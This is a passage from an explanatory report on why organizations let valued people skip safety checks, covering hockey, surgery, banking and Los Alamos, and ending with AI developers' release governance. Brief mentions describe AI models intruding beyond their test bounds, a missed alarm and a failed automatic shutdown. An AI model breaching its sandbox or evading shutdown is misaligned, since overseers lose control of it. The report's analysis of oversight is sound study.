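Wakeman and colleagues studied professional ice hockey, where referees watch every minute of play and record violations, to find out whether Adoboli's case was unusual. A referee sends an offender off the ice for two minutes for a minor offence or five for a major one, usually leaving the team a player short. Using 213,850 observations, each of one player in one game, from the National Hockey League's 2012–13 to 2017–18 seasons, they compared a player's penalty minutes over the previous five games with the playing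 time his coach gave him in the next.

Playing time rose with a player's penalty minutes, up to about nine over the five games, and then fell. Minor penalties brought more playing time. Major penalties had no clear effect, but they were rare. Coaches were apparently rewarding penalties that hurt their teams, because teams with more penalties in a game were less likely to win it.

The effect was small. The estimated slope implies that a player at the peak got about 24 seconds more ice time than one with no penalties, when the average was nearly 17 minutes a game. The effect may also have an innocent explanation. A player whose role in the team is growing spends more time on the ice, which gives him more chances to commit fouls, and he will probably get more time in the next game too. The main models adjust for the team's performance while he was playing and for how long he had worked with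 the coach, but not for how much he had played in those five games.

Wakeman and colleagues also report that the preference disappeared in playoff games and after five straight wins. These findings are weaker than they sound because both samples are much smaller than the main one, and the estimates are not clearly different from those for regular-season games and losing streaks.

For more control, the researchers ran an experiment with 224 people recruited online. They told participants that each was advising a team of four dice players, who were supposed to report their rolls honestly. The players were fictitious. Three reported ordinary results, and the researchers varied Player 2's results. After three rounds of five rolls each, the adviser chose one player for a bonus round whose score would be doubled and added to the team's total.

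| Player 2's reported rolls | Advisers who chose Player 2 | Rated commitment to the team (1–7) | Rated liability to the team (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3.5, as honest play would give | 4% | 3.97 | 2.45 |
| Average of 5, suspiciously high | 81% | 5.55 | 2.90 |
| A five every time, almost impossible | 51% | 5.79 | 4.59 |

Advisers saw both cheats as more committed than the honest player, but they saw only the blatant one as a liability.

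The jump from 4 to 81 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the moderate cheat also reported higher scores. An adviser who wanted the team to win had a good reason to choose whoever reported the most points, even if she disliked cheating. That motive is hard to distinguish from a fear of losing output. The comparison between the two cheats is less ambiguous because they reported the same total. It shows that people lose support when their rule-breaking is obvious, which is evidence that the preference has a limit but little evidence for the preference itself.

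Hockey also differs from the bank and the hospital because the referee works for the league. The coach may like a player who breaks rules, but the referee still sends him off. A manager's liking for rule-breakers leads to an exemption only when the manager can influence whoever enforces the rules.

### Power and attention to goals

The explanations so far concern the people around a star, but power may also change how the star behaves. *What makes powerful people tick* (Guinote, 2017) describes the psychologist Ana Guinote's review, in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, of laboratory experiments and of field studies of executives and employees. The review concludes that power energizes people and makes them want their goals more and pursue them harder. Guinote says this happens in areas they consider important.

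In an experiment, *Getting what you want* (2010) measured how easily ideas came to mind while people worked towards a goal. For powerful participants, ideas related to the goal came to mind much more easily than other ideas, but this advantage faded as soon as they finished. Participants without power showed a smaller difference during the task and kept the goal in mind afterwards.

This suggests that a professor absorbed in an experiment may barely notice a report about waste containers, which fits the case of the professor who ignored the same findings for years because he thought them unimportant. But powerful people can attend closely to details when the task requires it, so the research gives no reason to think they are careless in general. A professor who regarded safety as part of the experiment might well be more thorough than anyone else.

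Inattention explains why people overlook a requirement better than it explains why they ignore it after being told. Macchiarini went ahead after officials had told him he needed a permit, and Leeson paid close attention to Barings' controls because he had to get around them. The theory also doesn't explain why a gatekeeper lets a powerful person through, so it covers at most half of the problem. The experiments measured mental processes over short tasks, not compliance with safety rules over years.

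### When high status brings harsher punishment

*Fall from Grace*, by Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel, reviews some of the many studies that find high status makes punishment worse. Winners of a magazine's "CEO of the Year" award lost more pay than other chief executives when their companies did badly. High-status members of the British parliament faced more severe consequences than low-status members for the same alleged offence. In general, studies of blatant offences find that high-status people are treated more harshly, while studies of ambiguous offences have mixed results.

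*When deviant leaders are punished more than non-leaders* (Karelaia and Keck, 2013) reports four studies on whether the severity of an offence changes how harshly people punish leaders compared with subordinates. Severity meant how much the offence harmed others. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, people are more lenient towards leaders for most misbehaviour but punish them more harshly for the most severe offences.

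Kakkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of high status to explain the disagreement over ambiguous offences. Dominant people get their way by being assertive, controlling and sometimes intimidating, while prestigious people are respected for their skill and their willingness to share it. The researchers expected observers to see a dominant person's ambiguous act as deliberate and to give a prestigious person the benefit of the doubt.

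The first study used hockey records for 756 players over two seasons to compare how many minutes of minor penalties each player received per game. It measured prestige as the part of a player's salary that his performance, age and previous pay could not explain. It measured dominance by combining salary with his face's width-to-height ratio, which earlier studies had linked to aggressive behaviour. Prestigious players received fewer penalty minutes, and high-status players with wide faces received more.

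Both measures are indirect, and wide-faced players may simply commit more fouls. Kakkar and colleagues adjusted for each player's penalties in the previous season, but this only partly addresses the problem. The two hockey studies also conflict, because Wakeman and colleagues count penalty minutes as rule-breaking while Kakkar and colleagues count them as punishment. If referees treat players differently by status, penalty minutes are a flawed record of who broke the rules. Wakeman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each player with himself.

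A second study, with 152 participants in 38 groups, is easier to interpret. An actor posed as a participant and led each group in ranking items needed for survival at sea, behaving in either a dominant or a prestigious way. The members later learned that he had been given £5 to share with another person, who received almost none of it. This might have been greed, but there was a 30 per cent chance that a computer had overruled his choice. Members then picked four questions for him to answer, at 10 pence for each correct answer.

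They gave the dominant leader an average of 1.86 hard questions and the prestigious leader 1.60. The difference was statistically significant, but it could have cost the dominant leader no more than about 3 pence. A manager who punishes a star surgeon risks much more, so the result may not carry over.

Another study asked 491 people online to judge a senior executive in a written scenario, such as one accused of underpaying tax. Across their studies, Kakkar and colleagues say observers treated dominant people more harshly because they thought those people had acted intentionally and gave them less credit for past good behaviour. Bauer College of Business' *What’s Your Intention?* (2020) likewise reports that whether people thought a leader intended to harm others had by far the biggest influence on how severely they punished the leader.

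People are therefore most likely to be lenient when the offence looks minor or accidental, when the offender is respected, and when they belong to the offender's group or depend on the offender's work. They are more likely to be harsh when the harm is serious and looks deliberate. These conditions are only approximate, because most of the experiments varied just one or two of them at a time.

A safety gate comes early, before anyone can see the harm. At the Karolinska in June 2011, an application to an ethics board was missing and the patient was still alive. In November 2008, UCLA had a report about lab coats. At that stage a breach looks like a paperwork problem, its purpose seems good, and the person judging it often works with the offender. Prosecutors and the public judge the same conduct after someone has died or the money has gone. Both groups of findings can therefore be right, and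 the punishment can be severe without having made the gate any stronger before the harm occurred.

### The case for expert discretion

Some exemptions are sensible. The people who write a rule can't foresee every case, and an expert will sometimes see that following it would do harm. JPMorgan's risk managers may have been right about one of their limits, and AI developers have good reason to switch classifiers off in some tests. A gatekeeper who stops good work also does harm, but few people notice when a patient misses a treatment as a result.

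Trust can also save effort. If a surgeon has done 500 operations with excellent results, inspectors may do more good by watching a beginner. This argument works only if someone other than the surgeon measured the results, and if they come from the same kind of work. No one else had measured Leeson's results. Macchiarini's record was in a different kind of work, since the referees who admired his technique also warned about his judgement.

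Research on high-reliability organizations seems to support discretion. These organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, run dangerous operations with very few accidents. The researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list deference to expertise among the habits typical of these organizations. When something goes wrong, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

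Deference to expertise often takes authority away from the star. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees an obstruction on the deck can stop a landing, because at that moment the sailor knows something the pilot and the captain do not. At the Karolinska, deference to expertise would have meant listening to the four doctors who had compared the records with the published papers and were among the people who knew most about how the patients were doing. At Barings, it would have meant listening to a settlements clerk who worked out that the Singapore office was inventing its figures.

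People can also have discretion over how they do their work without having the power to waive checks on themselves. Suppose a chemist thinks the standard lab coat is dangerous with a particular solvent because the fabric melts. She probably knows more than the safety officer, who should take her advice seriously. But the officer, or a committee with no stake in the experiment, should decide whether to change the rule, and the change should apply to everyone who uses that solvent. If the chemist decides for herself, nobody else finds out whether she was right, and colleagues with the same problem keep wearing the dangerous coat.

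The Karolinska's surgeons likewise deserved a strong say in whether a plastic windpipe could be stitched in place, but someone else should have decided whether the operation needed ethical review.

Emergencies are harder because a surgeon with a dying patient may have no time to ask anyone before acting. She can still explain herself afterwards to someone who has the power to disagree.

### Exemptions that nobody investigates

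Investigators arrive after a disaster, so they don't examine the hospital where a celebrated surgeon skipped a review and the patient recovered, or the bank where a trader exceeded a limit and made money. They also miss most of the controls that worked, because when a committee refuses an operation, there are no victims and no scandal to investigate.

Suppose that 8,000 out of 10,000 hospitals let a star surgeon skip a check, and that 1 per cent of hospitals have a disaster whether or not they allow this. Investigators would examine 100 disasters and find a skipped check in 80 of them, even though the skipping made no difference. Now suppose that only 2,000 hospitals allow it and investigators still find a skipped check in 80 of 100 disasters. Their reports would look the same as before, but the risk of disaster would be 16 times as high in the hospitals that allow skipping (4 per cent) as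 in the others (0.25 per cent).

For the same reason, the unenforced finding in every row of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. Large organizations generate warnings all the time, and after a disaster investigators look for the ones that people ignored. They would probably also find ignored warnings in organizations where nothing went wrong. Warnings also look different in hindsight. The alarm at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 now looks like a missed chance to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, but the on-call staff saw it among whatever else was happening that day.

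The records are missing for systematic reasons. Wakeman and colleagues asked regulators in the United States and Europe for text gathered in their cases against banks that had rigged interest rates. Both said the material was effectively unavailable because the companies had successfully lobbied against its disclosure. Wakeman and colleagues also cite research finding that fewer than 5 per cent of settlements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission involve an admission about the violation. JPMorgan's admission in 2013 was therefore unusual, and scholars know more about its risk limits than about those of banks that lost less or settled more quietly.

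So the cases can't show how common exemptions are, whether stars break more rules than their colleagues, how much an exemption raises the chance of a disaster, or whether exemptions do more harm than good on average. Answering these questions requires records of people who did not cause a disaster. The university inspection records come closest, though they measure violations rather than injuries. Anthropic also searched its test records beyond the runs already known to have gone wrong, but it counted intrusions by models and did not compare favoured researchers with others.

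Inquiries are better at establishing how a particular control failed, because the evidence for that comes from the case itself. Independent record-keeping would have exposed Leeson, no matter how many other traders ran their own back offices without trouble. An organization can also justify a check without knowing the average effect of skipping it. If most exemptions save a few days but a rare one kills a patient or destroys a bank, the organization can reasonably refuse them all, though it should admit that this will sometimes delay good work for no benefit.

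## Measures tried on surgeons, traders and scientists

Hospitals, banks and laboratories have tried several ways to make valued people follow the same rules as everyone else. Some publish each person's results, and some let junior staff halt the work. Others send a colleague to talk to the person privately, make managers personally answerable, or redesign the job so that nobody can skip the precaution. Researchers have tested the medical measures much more thoroughly than the rest, but mostly on large groups of doctors, so the findings apply more to ordinary doctors than to stars.

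### Heart surgery on babies in Bristol

Between 1991 and 1995, an estimated 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than would have died at a typical English unit. The estimate comes from the BRI Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Professor Ian Kennedy that finished in 2001. Its experts found that Bristol's death rate for children under one was probably double the English rate, though they could not say which babies would have lived elsewhere. Some clinicians said they had treated sicker children, but the experts found that this could not explain the difference.

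James Wisheart, a senior heart surgeon, was also medical director of the trust that ran the hospital. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist worried about the deaths, wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990. He then collected figures and took them to more and more colleagues. Nobody told him he was wrong to do so, but they told him to verify his figures and discuss them with colleagues, including those whose work worried him. Roylance had let staff know not to bring him problems, and the trust's board had no tradition of looking at surgical results.

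The inquiry described a "club culture" in which a few people had too much control, but called the staff dedicated and well-motivated. It also called the hospital "awash with data", and the clinicians were not hiding their results from one another. By 1990 they had data showing they were doing worse than other centres, but they took false comfort from that year's figures, which turned out to be an exception.

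No one outside the group had a clear duty to act on the data. The national body that oversaw such specialist units thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the college thought the national body or the trust was doing it. This was a coverage gap because nobody had set a standard that the surgeons' results had to meet. The hospital formally stopped the operations in 1995, five years after Bolsin's letter, but some still went ahead.

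### Publishing surgeons' results

Publishing surgeons' death rates lets people judge them by figures they can check instead of by reputation. A fair comparison has to allow for how ill the patients were. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people, and a statistical model based on their ages and illnesses predicts six deaths. If four die, the surgeon has done better than expected, even if a colleague with healthier patients has a lower death rate.

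In 1989, New York became the first American state to require the reporting of heart surgery results. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on what followed. Between 1989 and 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate after coronary bypass surgery fell from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent, with declines among good, middling and poor performers. Publication may explain only part of the fall. The state began publishing bypass deaths in 1991, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006), so some of the improvement probably came before anyone outside the profession saw the figures.

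Patients seem to have ignored the figures. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reports that Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard examined New York's data from 1989 to 2002 and found that hospitals with good results did not gain market share. Patients had good reason to check the figures, because the risk-adjusted death rate was 1.58 per cent for patients of the top tenth of surgeons and 3.20 per cent for patients of the bottom tenth.

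The surgeons did react. After publication, 20 per cent of those in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5 per cent of the others. This is some of the best evidence that any measure changed what individual senior doctors did, but some of the surgeons may have left for other reasons. Their median age was 61, and 10 of the 18 who answered a survey said the report card had not influenced them. Of the 25 whom Jha and Epstein could trace, nine were still doing bypass operations elsewhere, so their departure may have made patients safer in New York but not in the places they moved to.

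Chance can also make a competent surgeon look dangerous. Suppose every surgeon in a state has a true death rate of 2 per cent and does 100 operations a year. In any year, bad luck alone will give about one surgeon in seven at least four deaths, double the average. Over three years, only about one in 50 will have a rate that high. New York published surgeons' figures only for three-year periods, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Epstein warned that labelling the wrong doctors as poor performers could have "very unfortunate consequences".

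### Do surgeons avoid risky patients?

The main objection to publication is that surgeons can improve their figures by turning away the patients most likely to die. Risk adjustment is meant to remove this incentive, but no model includes everything a surgeon notices at the bedside. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less willing to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published deaths for bypass surgery but not for operations on torn aortas.

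Surgeons may have acted on that reluctance. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002) summarizes research finding that, under report cards like New York's, doctors and hospitals avoided every kind of heart surgery for sicker patients. Those patients then had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Healthier patients had more bypass operations, which raised spending without measurably improving their health.

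Public reporting went much better in English bowel cancer surgery. In June 2013 the National Health Service began publishing death rates for named surgeons. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, compared patients from before and after the change, 111,431 in all. Unlike earlier researchers, they counted everyone with the diagnosis, including people who never had an operation, so they could see whether surgeons had begun to turn patients away.

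| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Major operations recorded as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Surgeons operated on the same share of patients, and those patients were about as ill as before. The fourth row is a check for cheating. The published figures covered only planned operations, so a hospital could have protected a surgeon by relabelling a planned operation as urgent, but the figures in that row hardly changed. Surgeons could not edit the data themselves, and the deaths came from national records.

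Deaths after planned surgery were already falling and began to fall faster, while deaths after emergency surgery, which the health service did not publish by surgeon, stayed level. This makes it more likely that publication helped, though another improvement in planned surgery could have had the same effect. Vallance and colleagues tested only the effect of adding surgeons' names, since the national audit had been publishing each hospital's results since 2010.

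The results may differ partly because heart patients often have alternatives to surgery, such as drugs, so a surgeon can more easily justify turning a patient down. Policy can also reduce the incentive to turn patients down. Some authorities in the United States stopped counting patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors then became less reluctant to treat them.

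The research as a whole leans in favour of public reporting. A systematic review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, found 22 studies of its effect on deaths, all from the United States and Canada. Twelve found a benefit, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results and one found harm. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and nearly all of the studies were about heart patients.

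Most of the trainees in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* believed that publishing outcomes had made surgeons avoid risk and that people manipulated the data. These beliefs are weaker evidence than patients' records, but a trainee who expects blame after a death may well turn down a difficult case.

British heart surgeons have been developing a programme to judge whole teams instead of individuals, according to *Unit and outcome data*, a page by their professional society, SCTS. Team figures are fairer because nurses and anaesthetists also affect whether a patient survives. But these figures could hide a dangerous star surgeon. If four surgeons have a death rate of 2 per cent and a fifth, equally busy, has 4 per cent, the unit's rate is an unremarkable 2.4 per cent.

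England also has a private portal that shows consultants their own results. More than 2,800 of them use it regularly, and medical directors can get access too, according to Getting It Right First Time's *Personal procedure data in the NCIP portal now rolled out*. Private figures give surgeons less reason to avoid risky patients than published ones do. But they depend on a medical director who is willing to act, and at Bristol the medical director was one of the surgeons.

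Outcome data work only where a person does the same thing many times. They would eventually show that a surgeon's bypass patients were dying too often, but three patients were too few to judge Macchiarini's plastic windpipes. A new and dangerous procedure has to be checked before the first operation.

### Nurses who can stop doctors

Giving junior staff the authority to stop work takes effect earlier, while the harm can still be avoided. The best-known example concerns central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs to very ill patients. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause fatal infections. The precautions are simple: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes, cleaning the skin and removing the tube as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

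In Michigan, 103 intensive care units joined a programme called Keystone to make sure doctors took these precautions. According to *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control*, a review of safety methods, the programme included training, a cart with all the supplies, a checklist, a daily discussion of which lines to remove, and permission to stop anyone who left out a step. A nurse who saw a senior doctor start without sterile drapes could make him begin again.

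The nurses' permission to stop doctors came from the doctors' superiors, which probably mattered. Each unit's team included a senior hospital manager as well as a doctor and a nurse who led the work, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, a comparison of such programmes. A nurse who stopped a doctor could therefore rely on a rule that his superiors had agreed to in advance, rather than on her own standing against his.

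Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 days that patients spent with a line in place. *Prevention of central line-associated bloodstream infections* reports that the median fell to zero within three months, meaning that at least half the units had no infections, though others may still have had some.

The original study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that infections were falling anyway. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of an English programme modelled on Keystone, summarizes later research that addressed this problem. In one analysis, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, though the difference was not significant for deaths within 30 days. More convincingly, a trial elsewhere assigned the programme to groups of hospitals at random, and infections in those hospitals fell faster than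 the general trend.

None of this research isolates the effect of nurses' power to stop a doctor. The carts, the training or the attention of a senior manager might have caused most of the fall in infections. Hospitals in Spain began with checklists alone, and their infections did not fall until they adopted the full programme. So the checklist was not enough by itself, but the Spanish result doesn't show which other parts of the programme reduced infections.

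The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes the team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after they introduced it. The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. A 2014 study of 101 of those hospitals found that the death rate had gone from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

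Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since fewer of their patients were dying to begin with. The earlier study also had no control group, so its result may overstate the checklist's benefit. How hospitals introduce a checklist probably matters too. A hospital can order every team to fill in a form without giving anyone the power to halt an operation, and the team can then tick the boxes without pausing. *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (Cooper, Spain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a nurse who asks for the required pause and hears the surgeon reply, "Let's get going without all this time out nonsense." If the operation then goes ahead, the surgeon has exempted himself from the check, and the form may still record it as completed.

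### Confidential talks that escalate

A nurse who loses that argument can still report the surgeon. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed a programme that responds to such reports with a series of private talks. After a worrying report, a trained colleague of similar standing tells the doctor about it without trying to decide who was right. If the reports form a pattern, a colleague shows the doctor how his record compares with others'. If he still doesn't improve, someone with authority over him intervenes, and the last step is discipline.

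The design addresses two problems that university safety inspectors had. The messenger is another doctor, so the recipient can't easily question the messenger's right to complain. The next step is fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide whether this surgeon is too valuable to confront. The early talks are also confidential, so a proud person can change without admitting anything in public.

Most of the reports come from people with less power than the person they report. In a sample of 120 reports from Vanderbilt, nurses had filed 70 per cent, and the reports were most often about staff physicians, according to *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*. Very few doctors are reported repeatedly. Of the 35,120 physicians in *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, 9.1 per cent had at least one report and 1.0 per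 cent had a repeated pattern, compared with 1.9 per cent of surgeons. A hospital can therefore concentrate on a few doctors, but only if staff are willing to report the most important ones, since a surgeon whom everyone fears might have no reports.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether a hospital can learn anything about patients' safety from these reports. They matched the reports on 202 surgeons at two academic medical centres with the records of 13,653 patients. Complications occurred within 30 days in 10.7 per cent of patients whose surgeon had no reports in the previous three years, and in 14.1 per cent of those whose surgeon had at least four.

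Part of that gap arose because surgeons with more reports had sicker patients and longer operations. After adjustment for these differences, complications were 14.3 per cent more common for surgeons with one to three reports and 11.9 per cent more common for those with four or more. These increases are relative, so on a base of 10.7 per cent the first is about 1.5 extra complications per 100 patients.

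The adjusted result is fragile. It is of borderline statistical significance, and surgeons with many reports did no worse than those with a few, though a real effect would probably grow with the number of reports. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. Rude surgeons may also get cases that are harder in ways that the records don't include. The study is a reason to take the reports seriously, but it doesn't prove that bad behaviour causes complications.

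It also didn't test the talks. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the escalating programme reduced complaints from both patients and co-workers, even about doctors with persistent patterns. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because the programme picks doctors when their complaints are unusually high. A surgeon with six reports in a bad year will often have fewer the next year even if nobody speaks to him. The people who developed the programme also did much of this research. Cooper and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether surgeons who become calmer then have fewer complications.

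The talks also depend on the last step, discipline, because a surgeon who is sure the hospital will never discipline him can be polite to every messenger and change nothing. The university's threat to close laboratories got results even though it had never closed one, but a hospital can't assume that no star will test its threat.

### Personal liability for bankers

Banks have long relied on separation of duties, under which traders do not record their own trades. Nick Leeson could record his because this control was missing. Banks can also make a trader take two weeks' leave without access to their systems. Someone else must then run his positions, answer questions about them and settle the payments, so a fraud that needs daily attention is likely to be discovered. Neither measure requires anyone to suspect the trader or judge his talent, so a bank can apply both to its best earner without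 insulting him.

The evidence for both measures comes mainly from frauds that happened without them, not from comparisons between banks. Leave also exposes a problem only if the bank follows up on what is discovered. Barings failed to do this when the exchange asked about Leeson's secret account while he was away.

Deferring pay can reduce what a banker gains from taking hidden risks. Suppose a trader earns a bonus of £1 million, and the bank pays £400,000 now and the rest over four years. If the bank discovers after a year that his profits were false, it can cancel what it hasn't yet paid (malus). It may also be able to reclaim what it has already paid (clawback). His managers' bonuses can be at risk in the same way, which gives them a reason to ask where his profits come from.

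Britain went further after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in 2016, gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators must approve these managers and can take action against those who fail to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. Banks must certify every year that other staff who take significant risks are fit for their jobs. A firm that hires such people must get references covering their last six years.

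These rules address the kind of confusion Barings had over who supervised Leeson, because a manager named as responsible for the Singapore office could not easily have blamed someone else. They also change the incentives of the person who has to refuse a star, because giving way might still protect this year's profits but could end that person's own career.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, published the main official assessment, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, in 2020. In its survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The regulator advised caution because it supervises the firms it surveyed. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, added that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions the regime covers.

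A Banking Standards Board survey, which asked bank employees instead of managers, is somewhat better evidence. The share who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. But the survey covered a growing range of staff over those years, and nobody asked the same question in banks without such a regime.

Records of what banks and regulators did are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. They had roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, and in about four and a half years they sent 16 such notices about the people in them. The number might be low because managers behaved well, or because firms avoided formal discipline. The Prudential Regulation Authority called the total modest but couldn't say what the right number would be.

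The regulator had never formally rejected a candidate either. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. Some of those withdrawals were probably refusals in practice, since a firm that expects a rejection can withdraw first to avoid embarrassment. As a result, outsiders can't tell how strict the regulator is.

Firms reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to reduce someone's bonus. But the rules on pay were older than the regime, and the regulator found no sign that the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent. The regulator had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, but the completed cases mostly involved breaches of earlier standards.

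In April 2026, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* confirmed that the government and both regulators aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026) says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer. That may be true, but a system's good reputation among the people who run it and work under it doesn't show that it changed their behaviour.

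### Louis Slotin's screwdriver

All the measures so far try to influence how someone makes a dangerous choice. Managers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, eventually took that choice away.

The physicist Louis Slotin had assembled the first atomic weapon, and few people knew more about building them, according to the National Park Service's *Slotin Building*. Part of his work was to test by hand how close a piece of plutonium was to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going. On 21 May 1946, while showing colleagues the method, he lowered a half-shell of beryllium over a plutonium core. Beryllium reflects neutrons back into the plutonium, so closing the shell completely would start the reaction. Slotin kept it slightly open with a screwdriver blade.

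The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin stopped the reaction by pulling the halves apart almost at once, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died nine days later. Others in the room also received heavy doses, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*.

The laboratory had been warned. Harry Daghlian had died after dropping a metal block onto the same core in August 1945. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, had told Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he went on. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) explains that the laboratory had accepted the danger because the war made speed important, and assembling the pieces by hand let scientists change an experiment quickly.

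After Slotin's death, Los Alamos ended hands-on experiments of this kind and used remote-controlled machines instead (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2014). An operator can still make a mistake at the controls but will survive it, because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. Someone 100 metres away receives about one forty-thousandth of the dose at half a metre, even without walls in between.

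Unlike Leeson, Slotin had real skill, but it did not protect him, because even an expert's hand can slip. A rule that only experts might do the experiment by hand would still have allowed him to do it. With remote handling, nobody has to decide whether a particular scientist is good enough for an exception.

The history also suggests that an organization is more likely to accept such a change when it is under less pressure to move fast. Work by hand continued after Daghlian's death. By the time Slotin died, the war was over and the laboratory could more easily slow down for safety. Managers who still believed they were in a race might have continued the work by hand despite his death. Physical controls also have to work when needed, as OpenAI found in September 2026, when its automatic shutdown failed.

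### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how well researchers have shown that they changed conduct or results.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop authority for juniors, within a wider programme | Controlled studies and a randomized trial of central-line programmes | Nobody has separated the power to stop a doctor from the rest of the programme |
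| 2 | Publishing results | Large studies of patients' records, mostly favourable | Some surgeons avoid risky patients, and the figures need many similar cases |
| 3 | Removing the choice physically | The change at Los Alamos, and the physics of distance | One laboratory's history, with no comparison |
| 4 | Confidential talks that escalate | Falls in complaints after the talks | Complaints might have fallen anyway, and the effect on patients is unknown |
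| 5 | Structural rules and personal liability in banks | Past frauds, for separation of duties; surveys, for the Senior Managers Regime | Almost no comparison with banks that lacked the rules |

The middle of this order is debatable. Researchers have collected far more data on the talks than on remote handling, but it is much easier to see why remote handling works. The last row also combines measures of unequal strength. Separation of duties has a stronger case than its place suggests, since it would probably have exposed Leeson. The Senior Managers Regime has had more formal evaluation, but there is less evidence that it changed any particular decision.

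If the measures were ranked instead by how hard they are for a star to escape, remote handling and separation of duties would come first, because they work even when everyone admires the person they restrain. Stop authority would rank lower, because it depends on a nurse being willing to use it against the most powerful doctor in the hospital, and the central-line studies did not test that case separately.

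## Making AI developers' gates bind researchers and executives

When a bank separates trading from record-keeping, clerks expose false trades through their ordinary work, without needing to be brave. Safety reviews at AI developers depend much more on individual courage, because the executives who want to release a model usually also decide whether it is safe enough, and they often choose their own advisers.

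### Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision on a release to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also decides how much remaining risk to accept and what resources the safety work gets. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can act without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who opposes a launch that leadership wants still needs leadership's goodwill to keep her seat.

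The group does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This is an improvement on 2023, when Mira Murati had to ask OpenAI's top lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore revise a threshold that would block a launch. One clause already allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen. The announcement would make it harder to rewrite the limit quietly, as JPMorgan did, but OpenAI would still decide whether it had met the conditions.

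The framework also did not yet specify safeguards for models at its most important threshold, Critical. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model got that far. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the update had not appeared. OpenAI had paused some training and set new controls in August, so it did not ignore the threshold. But it was writing the safeguards while they were holding up a valuable model, which is when a company has the most reason to make them easy to meet.

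### What the 2025 restructuring added

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its non-profit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for several promises about safety.

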